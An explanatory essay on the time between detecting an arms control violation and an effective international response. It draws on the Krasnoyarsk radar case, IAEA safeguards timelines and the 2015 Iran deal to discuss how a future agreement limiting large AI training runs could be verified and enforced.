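# Time from Detecting an Arms Control Violation to an Effective International Response

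## What is being timed, and who can respond

An arms control agreement limits the weapons that states may build, test or keep. When a state breaks one, others have to notice, work out what they have seen, and then stop the violator or make sure it gains nothing. This has often taken years. In July 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, an American satellite detected a large new radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty allowed none. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it in September 1989. A training run, the continuous computation on many thousands of chips that produces an AI model, lasts weeks or months. If resolving a banned training run took as long as the Krasnoyarsk case, the violator would have its model for more than five years before agreeing to give it up.

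A model learns through training, in which software feeds it an enormous number of examples and adjusts the strength of its internal connections each time it makes a mistake. The first part of training, which takes the most computation, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. States might want to limit the largest runs because the resulting models could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks, or could escape human control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that held back alone would fall behind its rivals. States might therefore want to set limits by agreement, though no such agreement is in force.

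The United States lost little by waiting six years in the case of the radar. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, judge that the radar could not have contributed meaningfully to a defence of Soviet territory against missiles. The harm from a delay depends on what the violator can do with it. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, included this idea in his standard for a good treaty in a speech of December 1987, whose text is in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze considered verification effective if it catches any militarily significant violation in time to respond, and he argued that the prospect of being caught in time also deters the other side from trying.

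The timing covers two processes: the violator's progress toward a forbidden capability and everyone else's response. Breakout time is how long the violator would need to reach that capability after deciding to pursue it. The response window is whatever remains of that time in which a response can still deny the violator the advantage. Everyone else's response has many more parts than the violator's breakout.

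### The sequence of dates

The start of a violation is usually the date that outsiders know least well. American analysts concluded that construction near Krasnoyarsk had been under way for several years before the satellite found the site; cloud and the long Arctic night had helped to hide it. For a training run, the start would depend on the wording of the agreement. If the agreement bans only the computation, the violation starts when the chips begin to calculate, but if it also bans hidden data centres, the violation starts when construction does. The broader ban could give inspectors useful extra time, since the fastest build of a frontier facility so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

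Detection is the first time another state or an inspectorate observes the forbidden activity, whether or not it understands what it sees. If a photograph sits in an archive for a year before anyone examines it closely, the response time still runs from the day the photograph was taken. This strict rule makes governments look slower than they felt at the time, but the alternative is to let them decide when the timing starts.

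Judgement comes when the observer concludes internally that the activity is a violation. The analysis between detection and judgement can take a long time, because the data may be ambiguous or the treaty text may not settle whether the observed activity is forbidden. Podvig and Woolf add that these assessments are almost always a matter of judgement and sometimes rest more on political considerations than technical ones.

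The next step is the charge, when someone confronts the accused. Private and public charges need separate dates because months or years can lie between them. Charges are often delayed because telling a violator what a government knows may also reveal how it knows, and because a government that wants its allies to join the accusation has to persuade them first. Protecting sources can also slow a case after the first charge. The United States raised its concerns about a Russian cruise missile with Moscow in 2013, as Podvig and Woolf recount, but did not identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017, and it withheld from Russia and the public evidence it had shown to some NATO allies.

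A formal finding is a decision that the state is not complying, made by the body responsible under the agreement. Most of the wait comes from legal procedure, including inspectors' reports, requests for explanation, meetings and votes. Many agreements have no such body, and therefore no formal finding.

The first costly response is the first measure that leaves the violator materially worse off, such as sanctions, a military counter-programme or a strike. Before taking such a measure, governments bargain with the accused state and at home. The Los Angeles Times reported that by early 1985 the Reagan administration had publicly accused Moscow over the radar but done nothing further. Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit offsetting violations, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted Moscow to clear up old charges before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted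 clearer language in the next treaty.

The effective response comes last. It ends the violation or denies the violator its benefit. Sanctions that hurt a government but leave its programme running are not effective. Even a violator that gives in needs time to do what it has promised. Mikhail Gorbachev promised in a September 1989 letter to take down the radar, but according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), an American source did not see evidence that the work had begun until May 1990.

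The response lag is the time from detection to effective response. If no effective response ever came, the lag is open. Governments often keep the date of detection secret, and people can disagree about what counts as effective. But nobody can respond before detection, and only an effective response solves the problem, so these two dates leave the least room for choosing a start or end that makes the response look better. The dates in between show where the time went, though their order varies. For example, a state that bombs a secret site may accuse the violator afterwards or not at all.

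### One case, several lags

Suppose a state secretly builds a uranium enrichment plant that its agreements forbid. The case is invented, and so are the dates.

| Event | Date | Months from detection |
|---|---|---|
| Construction begins (start) | January, year 1 | −17 |
| A satellite photographs the site (detection) | June, year 2 | 0 |
| Analysts conclude that it is an enrichment plant (judgement) | March, year 3 | 9 |
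| Diplomats raise it behind closed doors (private charge) | September, year 3 | 15 |
| A foreign minister announces it (public charge) | February, year 4 | 20 |
| The inspectorate's board finds non-compliance (formal finding) | November, year 4 | 29 |
| Sanctions begin (first costly response) | June, year 5 | 36 |
| The plant shuts down (effective response) | December, year 6 | 54 |

In this example, a diplomat defending the sanctions can count 7 months from the board's decision, while someone relying on newspapers would count 16 months from the public charge. The response lag is 54 months, and the time from groundbreaking to shutdown is 71 months. All four figures are correct, so comparisons between real cases can mislead unless they use the same starting and ending events.

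The time available for a response depends on how fast the violator works. If the plant needed 48 months from the start of construction to produce enough material for a bomb, it had enough in January of year 5, which left 31 months after detection to respond. The sanctions came five months too late and the shutdown almost two years too late. A six-month training run that began on the same date as construction would have ended eleven months before the first photograph.

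### Who can respond

Under the treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side monitors the other and judges its compliance. Both rely first on national technical means, which are their own satellites and other remote sensors. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which the Krasnoyarsk radar violated, obliged each party not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately hide things from them. It also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise questions about compliance, voluntarily exchange information, and agree on procedures for dismantling what the treaty prohibited. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the commission could not impose sanctions or any other penalty. The later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles set up similar commissions. A party that could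 not resolve its concerns in the commission could leave the treaty with six months' notice.

A treaty commission can work quickly when both sides want it to. In 2007 Russia flight-tested an existing single-warhead missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The START treaty on strategic arms required a new type to be visibly different from the old, and this one was not. By December the commission had agreed that Russia would mark the launcher with paint and fix a red-painted box to the missile's container. Podvig and Woolf think that the missile would normally have counted as a violation, and an arguably significant one, but the United States had apparently decided not to press the point. The dispute ended within months because the United States let it go, so the case doesn't show how fast a commission can make an unwilling state stop.

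The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes in states without nuclear weapons. It uses accounting checks and inspections, known as safeguards, to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to put matters right "forthwith" and reports the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, a step known as referral. If the state has not corrected itself "within a reasonable time", the Board may cut off the Agency's nuclear assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The article sets no deadline in days for any of these steps.

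The Board is a political body of 35 states. The Agency's General Conference elects 22 of them, and the others hold seats because they lead the world or their region in nuclear technology. A finding needs only a simple majority of those voting, so no single member can block one. But Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, observes that "non-compliance" still had no accepted definition after six reported cases. The Board need not prove that a state has made a weapon or diverted material to one; it can act if the Agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. Carlson warns against treating every unknown as guilt. The evidence should make diversion more likely than not, and inspectors must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers, which takes time.

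Unlike the Board, the Security Council can authorise force and order sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto either step. In the latest Iranian case, the Board took fifteen months to go from finding non-compliance to referring the case to the Council. It made the finding on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the Agency had already spent years investigating. Referral needed a second resolution, which the Board passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because both countries hold vetoes.

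States can also act alone, which avoids votes and vetoes, but they still need to know what they are hitting and what is left afterwards. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, one day after the Board's finding, and the United States soon joined in. The strikes should not be counted as enforcement of the Board's decision, and the lag was longer than a day because the underlying case had already been running for a long time. It is also unclear whether the strikes were effective. They destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or accounted for its enriched uranium, which before the attacks included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent.

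Nobody has yet settled who would fill these roles for an agreement on AI. Baker and colleagues follow the IAEA model in separating verification from enforcement, and leave enforcement to states, which could use anything from sanctions and export controls to cyber attacks and military strikes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to find forbidden computing, covers detection but does not specify the response. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give an executive council the power to demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, on a timetable of hours and days. The stated hope is that this would be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before taking protective action themselves.

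## Theories of what must follow detection

Around 1960, the American debate on arms control was mostly about detection, especially whether instruments could catch a hidden nuclear test. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this left out half of the problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter potential violators unless they fear that the consequences will outweigh their gain. In a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", he added that a government that expects detection may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001) reassessed the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

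Some invented numbers help here. Suppose cheating is worth 100 to the violator, inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, and the other side responds only by cancelling whatever the violator gained. The violator has a 10 per cent chance of keeping the 100 and otherwise ends up where it began, so cheating is still worth 10 on average. Better inspection shrinks that figure but cannot bring it to zero unless inspectors never miss. To make cheating a losing bet, the response also has to impose a loss. Call the gain G, the loss L, and the probability that the other side both detects the violation and responds to it r. Cheating stops paying when

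r × L > (1 − r) × G

If a response is certain to follow detection, r is 0.9 and any loss above about 11 is enough. If the violator thinks there is only an even chance of a response, r falls to 0.45 and the loss must exceed 122. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) presents a similar framework for short-notice inspections, combining the probability of detection with the value the evader places on cheating.

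### Four kinds of consequence

Iklé sorted the possible consequences for a detected violator into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration.

According to Roberts, Iklé doubted that anyone could quickly turn world opinion into political or military changes that would hurt the violator, because the public forgets so fast. He thought political and economic sanctions would do more, but mainly against cautious violators, since an adventurous one might be willing to bear them. Sanctions are also hard to keep up, because the injured country usually has long-term policies that seem more valuable than punishing a past violation. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also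 exploit their weaknesses.

Iklé therefore thought sanctions needed military measures behind them. The mildest such measure is restoration. If one side secretly tests a weapon, for example, the other resumes its own tests. For the cheater this amounts to "heads you lose, tails we're even", which is the case above where L is zero. Restoration may even leave the injured country temporarily behind, because a test programme left idle for years takes time to restart.

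Measures beyond restoration looked more promising. The injured country learns something about the violator's intentions from a violation, and it might respond by abandoning negotiated restraint altogether and building up its forces. The violator would then have to weigh a short-term gain against a long-term reversal of its military position. But the injured country would have to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and accepting the risks of a faster arms race.

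This was the main reason Iklé doubted that democracies would act. Their governments would have to ask the public for both sacrifices, perhaps over a violation that had not yet harmed anyone. People would have to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial. Even then, he expected some people to oppose any military measure because it raised the risk of nuclear war.

### What changed by 2001

The formal means of responding to violations had improved a great deal by the time Roberts wrote. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of them with their own commissions or inspectorates. In 1992 the Security Council's permanent members had declared that they would treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to peace. Yet Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, except where the violator's regime had changed, as in Russia. He concluded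 that the problem had hardly changed, even though its context had changed fundamentally.

Some responses had even become harder. Restoration makes little sense when the injured country no longer wants the weapon. The United States gave up its biological arsenal in 1969 and was not going to rebuild it in response to Russia keeping one. Allies had also learned to distrust American evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration had similar trouble over a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan. Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishing a violator.

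Roberts's worst cases were Iraq and North Korea. The Security Council was united on Iraq at first and backed its inspectors for several years. Then some members began to put oil trade ahead of disarmament, and by early 1998 Baghdad had divided the Council enough to rule out military action. Roberts, like most people at the time, thought the response was failing. But after the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The pressure had achieved more than outsiders could see, so even an effective response may be hard to date. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, as Roberts had feared.

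### Can exposure deter by itself?

The hope that detection might be enough has revived under the name "deterrence by detection". General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, used the phrase in 2021 to mean convincing an adversary that it can do nothing unseen and that the United States will publicise what it sees. Bilal Saab and Frank McKenzie, a retired general who had commanded American forces in the Middle East, recommended the approach against Iran. One of their examples was the release in November 2022 of intelligence that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq. No attack followed, but outsiders can't tell whether Iran had decided to attack.

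Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, calls the idea that exposing violations deters them a fallacy. He argues that exposure of the Krasnoyarsk radar did nothing to deter Soviet cheating, and that when the United States confronted Russia over the 9M729 missile, Russia denied the accusation and kept deploying the missile. He also notes that in early 2022 the United States published an unusually large amount of intelligence about Russian preparations to invade Ukraine, and Russia still invaded.

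The Soviet Union eventually agreed to take down the radar, so exposure may have aided a slow response even though it did not deter the violation. Ukraine is a clearer failure, but Washington's threat of severe sanctions failed there along with publicity. Vladimir Putin said just before the invasion that he expected the West to impose sanctions, which is what Iklé meant by a violator who thinks he can absorb the reaction. Trachtenberg accepts that publishing intelligence can help unite allies and can disrupt an opponent's propaganda, but argues that it will not stop a government that still expects to gain overall.

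### "Timely warning" in American law

A response also has to arrive soon enough to matter, and the United States wrote a version of this requirement into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Under the act, countries that had bought American reactors or fuel needed American consent to reprocess used fuel, which means separating out its plutonium. Used fuel is so radioactive that its plutonium is hard to turn into a bomb, but separated plutonium is much easier to use. In deciding whether a request would significantly increase the risk of proliferation, the Secretary of Energy had to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would get warning of any diversion "well in advance" of the time when the country could turn the material into a bomb.

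Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, stresses that timely warning differs from "timely detection", which is all the IAEA undertakes to provide. Timely detection means detection within the time it would take to convert the material, while timely warning requires some time to be left over. But the statutory test sets no number of days and doesn't specify what the United States would do with the remaining time.

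Officials soon disagreed about whether the test was technical. Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator John Glenn, one of the Act's main sponsors, thought it was essentially a technical comparison of how fast a country could convert the material with how fast anyone would notice. The Reagan administration also counted political factors. In 1987 it proposed an agreement giving Japan advance consent to reprocess for the life of the agreement, including at plants not yet built. Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded that this did not meet the timely warning standard. The GAO had found the executive branch's reading of the law permissible for an earlier agreement with Sweden. That agreement involved neither reprocessing in a state without nuclear weapons nor sending plutonium to one.

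A Senate motion to block the Japanese agreement failed by 53 votes to 30. By 1996 a 30-year agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, contained no consent rights. Greenberg, who opposes such long-term consents, calls this the systematic dismantling of the law and argues that no official can predict how timely a warning will be in thirty years. The administration's approach had some logic, since an ally like Japan is less likely to divert plutonium than a hostile state, but that lower risk would not give anyone more time to respond if the ally did divert it.

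### The IAEA's detection goals

The IAEA's numerical goals for detection time are based on estimates that its advisers offered in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The Agency starts with the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. In its 2001 Safeguards Glossary, the IAEA said that detection time should roughly match conversion time, and set the following goals for states where it had not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear material or activity.

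| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal | Time left if detection takes the full goal and conversion is at its slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | −20 days |
| Their oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | −9 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 0 |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 0 |

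The last column is calculated by subtraction, counting a month as 30 days. For the material that needs the least work to become bomb parts, inspectors could meet their goal and still arrive almost three weeks after the state had finished making the parts.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, finds the mismatch puzzling, because the estimate of 7 to 10 days seems sound. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He adds that the Agency inspects less often than its goals imply, because it lacks resources and member states resist. More frequent inspection would not fix the larger problem, which in his view is that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state, or for the Agency's staff to write their report and the Board to pass it to the Security Council.

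The Agency's figures assume an extreme case, a state that already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Most states have done none of this. Conversion time also leaves out transporting the material and assembling the weapon, which even a prepared state would still have to do. In the 2022 edition of its glossary, the IAEA kept the same conversion times but redefined detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon. It now tailors its inspections to each state, which suits the many that are years from a bomb but does little about the few that might be weeks away.

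### Militarily significant violations

A slower response was tolerable in arms control between Washington and Moscow, because a violator would need a long time to build a force large enough to matter and the United States had plenty of weapons to offset a violation. According to Podvig and Woolf, Paul Nitze's standard of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond had guided American negotiators since the 1970s. Each side already had thousands of warheads, so a few extra missiles would change little. Many of the treaty limits also matched forces that the two sides would probably have chosen anyway, so exceeding them would have brought little military benefit.

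When Nitze defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate, he expressed high confidence that the United States would have a very real prospect of getting "some indication" if the Soviet Union deployed a militarily meaningful force for any length of time. His assurance concerned detection, and he could leave the response to American military power. An agreement with many members has no such simple arrangement, because a violation that is significant to one member may hardly affect another. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and that East Asian states were just as uninterested in restoring Iraq's.

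### The Iran deal's year

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was meant to allow more time for a response by slowing the violator down. Its negotiators defined breakout time narrowly, as the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, the Obama administration estimated this at two to three months, and it wanted at least a year.

Breakout time in this sense depends mainly on how many centrifuges a state can run, how efficient they are and how much partly enriched uranium it can feed into them. Under the deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and its stockpile of low-enriched uranium from roughly 10,000 kilograms to 300. A breakout time of a year was meant to give inspectors time to notice a dash for a bomb and governments time to try diplomacy and sanctions before considering force. The deal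 also had a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions.

The one-year estimate was cautious because it left out the further time needed to build a weapon. But it also assumed that Iran would use its known plants, and a secret one could have shortened the time. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran then rebuilt its capacity. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days.

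### The common condition

All these standards depend on the same comparison. Let D be the time from the start of the violation to detection, R the response lag, and C the time from the start to completion of the forbidden capability. A response can prevent completion only if

D + R < C

The time available for a response is C − D, where C is the time needed to build the bomb and D is the time taken to detect the violation. The response time, R, must be no longer than this. The same calculation applies to a pause in AI development, where C is the time needed to finish a model.

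Suppose C is 12 months, as in the Iran deal, and inspectors detect a dash for weapons-grade uranium after one month. That leaves a window of 11 months. Suppose the IAEA then takes two months to confirm and report the finding, the Security Council takes three to agree on sanctions, and the sanctions take eight to make Iran stop. R is 13 months, so the response comes two months too late. Even with instant detection, it would be a month late. If detection still took a month, governments would have to cut at least two months from their own part of the process to succeed, and more to leave any margin.

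Thirteen months is not an especially pessimistic guess, since in the latest Iranian case the Board alone took fifteen months to move from its finding to a referral. Governments would presumably act faster if they saw a country rushing to build a bomb than they did over uranium traces from old sites.

A detection goal limits detection time (D) but not response time (R). Better detection can save at most the time that detection now takes, so if R alone is longer than C, the time the violator needs, no inspection system will be fast enough. The American timely warning standard requires D to be shorter than C but doesn't limit how long a government may take to respond. The Iran deal lengthened C to a year, which helps with any delay, but it could not guarantee that governments would finish responding within that year.

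A penalty imposed after the deadline may still discourage the next violator, and a state can still dismantle a radar or give up a bomb. But the violator can bargain from a stronger position once it has the capability. It can also shorten C by preparing as much as the agreement allows before breaking it, and lengthen R by denying the charge, disputing the evidence or offering talks whenever sanctions are close.

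## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1990

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against missiles. Each could keep a small defence, limited from 1974 to one site with 100 launchers. American supporters of the treaty reasoned that neither side would want to strike first if it could not block the other's retaliation.

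Large radars mattered because they take a long time to build. A country could make interceptor missiles in secret and deploy them fairly quickly. But according to a study quoted in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build and was far too big to hide from satellites. Building such radars in the wrong places would therefore give the other side years of warning that a national defence might follow. For this reason, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. From there a radar can detect incoming missiles, but it cannot track them across the country and guide interceptors to them. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt. American negotiators had asked for the right to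 approve these, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviet side refused both.

### A cheaper site

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that the Soviet government approved a new group of early-warning radars in September 1979, including one at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk. The Yeniseysk radar would close a gap in coverage to the northeast. But the site was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar pointed across eastern Siberia.

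Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two former Soviet arms control experts, later explained the choice of site. A legal site near Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost in harsh weather, without roads and railways to bring in materials. Michael Krepon quotes their account in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which says that the defence minister and the General Staff had the decisive influence and that the "economic rationale proved the determining factor". Former Soviet officials say their government knew that the site broke the treaty, but expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and dismiss it as a technical violation. It also had a cover story, that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

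Pentagon officials did not believe that cost explained the choice of site. They thought it was ideal for battle management, meaning tracking incoming warheads and directing interceptors against them.

### From detection to accusation

When American analysts identified the radar in July 1983, antenna modules already covered about three-quarters of the height of the transmitter's face. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) estimated, by comparison with similar radars, that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The United States had therefore missed the construction for at least two years before the response lag began, although the receiver building was about 86 metres high. Koch and colleagues note that American intelligence had no reason to make searching that region a priority.

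The photographs also gave good evidence that the radar was meant for early warning. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars. The battle-management radars near Moscow leaned at 25 degrees, and the radars used mainly for tracking satellites had several antennas tilted at up to 80 degrees to cover the whole sky.

The United States raised the matter in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission a few months after the discovery. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later he dropped the words "almost certainly".

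| Event | Date | Months from detection |
|---|---|---|
| Construction begins (start) | First half of 1981 | −30 to −24 |
| American analysts identify the radar (detection) | July 1983 | 0 |
| The United States raises it in the commission (private charge) | Late 1983 | 3 to 5 |
| Reagan reports it to Congress (public charge) | January 1984 | 6 |
| An internal Soviet note admits the breach | December 1986 | 41 |
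| US congressmen visit the site | September 1987 | 50 |
| The Soviet Union halts construction | October 1987 | 51 |
| The Soviet Union offers to dismantle the radar on conditions | July 1988 | 60 |
| Gorbachev promises to dismantle it without conditions | September 1989 | 74 |
| Shevardnadze admits the violation in public | October 1989 | 75 |
| First evidence of demolition (effective response) | May 1990 | 82 |

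The response lag was 74 months to the promise and 82 months to the first evidence of demolition. On either measure, more than 90% of the lag came after the United States made its accusation public.

### Six years of bargaining

In the commission, Soviet delegates insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was running. From October 1985, Soviet negotiators offered to stop work on it if the United States stopped building new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. American officials replied that they were only modernising radars that the treaty already permitted. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, but the United States did not agree to the trade.

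In May 1986, 34 months after detection, Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the limits in SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty on strategic arms, because of Soviet violations in general. This was the closest thing to a first response that penalized the Soviet Union, but it was weak because Reagan also said the United States would not deploy more missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union if the threat did not change significantly. Koch and colleagues found no response tailored to the radar and no evidence that anyone had considered economic sanctions.

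Soviet officials already knew that the Americans were right. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev (1986), deputy head of the Central Committee's defence department, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Gorbachev promised to dismantle it only 33 months later. In November 1987 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and other senior officials signed a memo (published in translation by the National Security Archive) that still proposed trading the radar for American concessions. As a last resort, they would dismantle its equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. Better evidence would not have shortened this part of the dispute, because the Soviet government was holding out for concessions.

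The Soviet Union had also invested heavily in the radar. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a Soviet official privately acknowledged in 1988 that it was in the wrong place, but said his side wanted to use it if possible because of the expense.

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three US congressmen, with staff and scientists, spend four hours at the site. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they found a shoddy installation at least two years from completion, with no visible protection against a nuclear blast. They thought it would probably never be usable for missile defence and concluded that it did not yet violate the treaty. But the visit also hurt the Soviet case, because the visitors said that the radar's location and direction conflicted with the treaty's requirements and doubted that it would be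 much use for tracking objects in space. Soviet delegates had to concede the last point in the commission.

On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction of the radar would stop for a year. Shultz answered that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantlement (Hoffman 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). The halt came 51 months after detection, and the radar apparently came no closer to working. One could therefore date the effective response from the halt, but most of the construction was already done and the Soviet Union could have resumed work at any time.

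By 1988 the delay itself had become an argument against a stronger response. The Pentagon wanted the Reagan administration to declare the radar a material breach, a violation serious enough to entitle the United States to suspend or end the treaty. The State Department opposed this. A paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* lists the arguments against, including that four years had passed since the discovery and that the Soviet Union had hinted it might take down the radar as part of a new strategic arms treaty. Colin Powell recalled in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that officials had also held back because they hoped the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar before the treaty's next five-yearly review. Reagan never declared a material breach.

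The threat of declaring a breach may still have helped. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, offered to dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* linked the offer to a recommendation by Reagan's advisers that he declare a breach. The Soviets meant the condition to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a national missile defence. Accepting it might have brought the promise to dismantle the radar 14 months earlier, but would have rewarded the Soviet Union for breaking the treaty.

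In September Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international space centre, and Karpov later asked whether dismantling only the transmitting antenna would be enough. The United States wanted both main buildings taken down to their foundations.

### Why the Soviet Union gave way

At talks in Wyoming in September 1989, just after Gorbachev's unconditional promise, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union had built an early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk for convenience and to save money. He also dropped the demand that a strategic arms treaty depend on limits to American missile defences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. So the Soviet Union gave up the radar without getting the concession it had wanted in return.

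On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman calls the claim of ignorance dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the bargaining memo two years earlier.

It helped that the breach was easy to demonstrate. Anyone could compare the radar's location and direction with the treaty, whereas the later American case against Russia's 9M729 missile rested on secret evidence about its range. Krepon points out that powerful American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, publicly rejected the Soviet cover story. Soviet leaders therefore had little reason to expect a new American president to drop the issue.

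Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness. The United States rejected every offer that would have left the radar standing, which helps explain why the Soviet Union eventually had to give it up. But firmness explains the timing less well, because the American position changed little over those six years. Firmness may even have lengthened the dispute, since a softer government could have settled earlier for a freeze or a new label for the radar.

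The larger change was in Moscow. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, wanted better relations with the West, lower military spending and a treaty to cut strategic arms. Even so, he was in power for 54 of the 74 months between the radar's detection and the Soviet promise to dismantle it. He had some reason to doubt that the radar would block an agreement. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with old agreements an essential prerequisite for new ones, but nine months later he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with the radar still standing.

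The strategic arms treaty, START, gave the United States more leverage. In August 1988 American negotiators said they could not conclude it while the radar existed. Podvig and Woolf add that American officials reportedly warned Soviet officials that the Senate might not consent to the treaty. By 1989 START was close to completion, so keeping the half-built radar could deprive Gorbachev of a treaty he wanted much more.

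Demolition was slow even then. In February 1990 American officials could report only that preparations for it might have begun. By then the Bush administration had privately decided not to hold up START if the Soviet Union accepted its demands and made reasonable progress. The two countries signed the treaty in 1991. By February 1993, 115 months after detection, the receiver building was down from 19 storeys to five, and the United States had agreed in principle that Russia could turn what remained into a furniture factory.

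### Did the delay matter?

The delay did little direct harm. The radar never operated, and in early 1985 Kenneth Adelman, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet damaged American security. The CIA considered the radar "potentially quite vulnerable", according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). Podvig argues that the gap in early-warning coverage it would have filled was not a serious problem, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were poorly suited to a disarming first strike.

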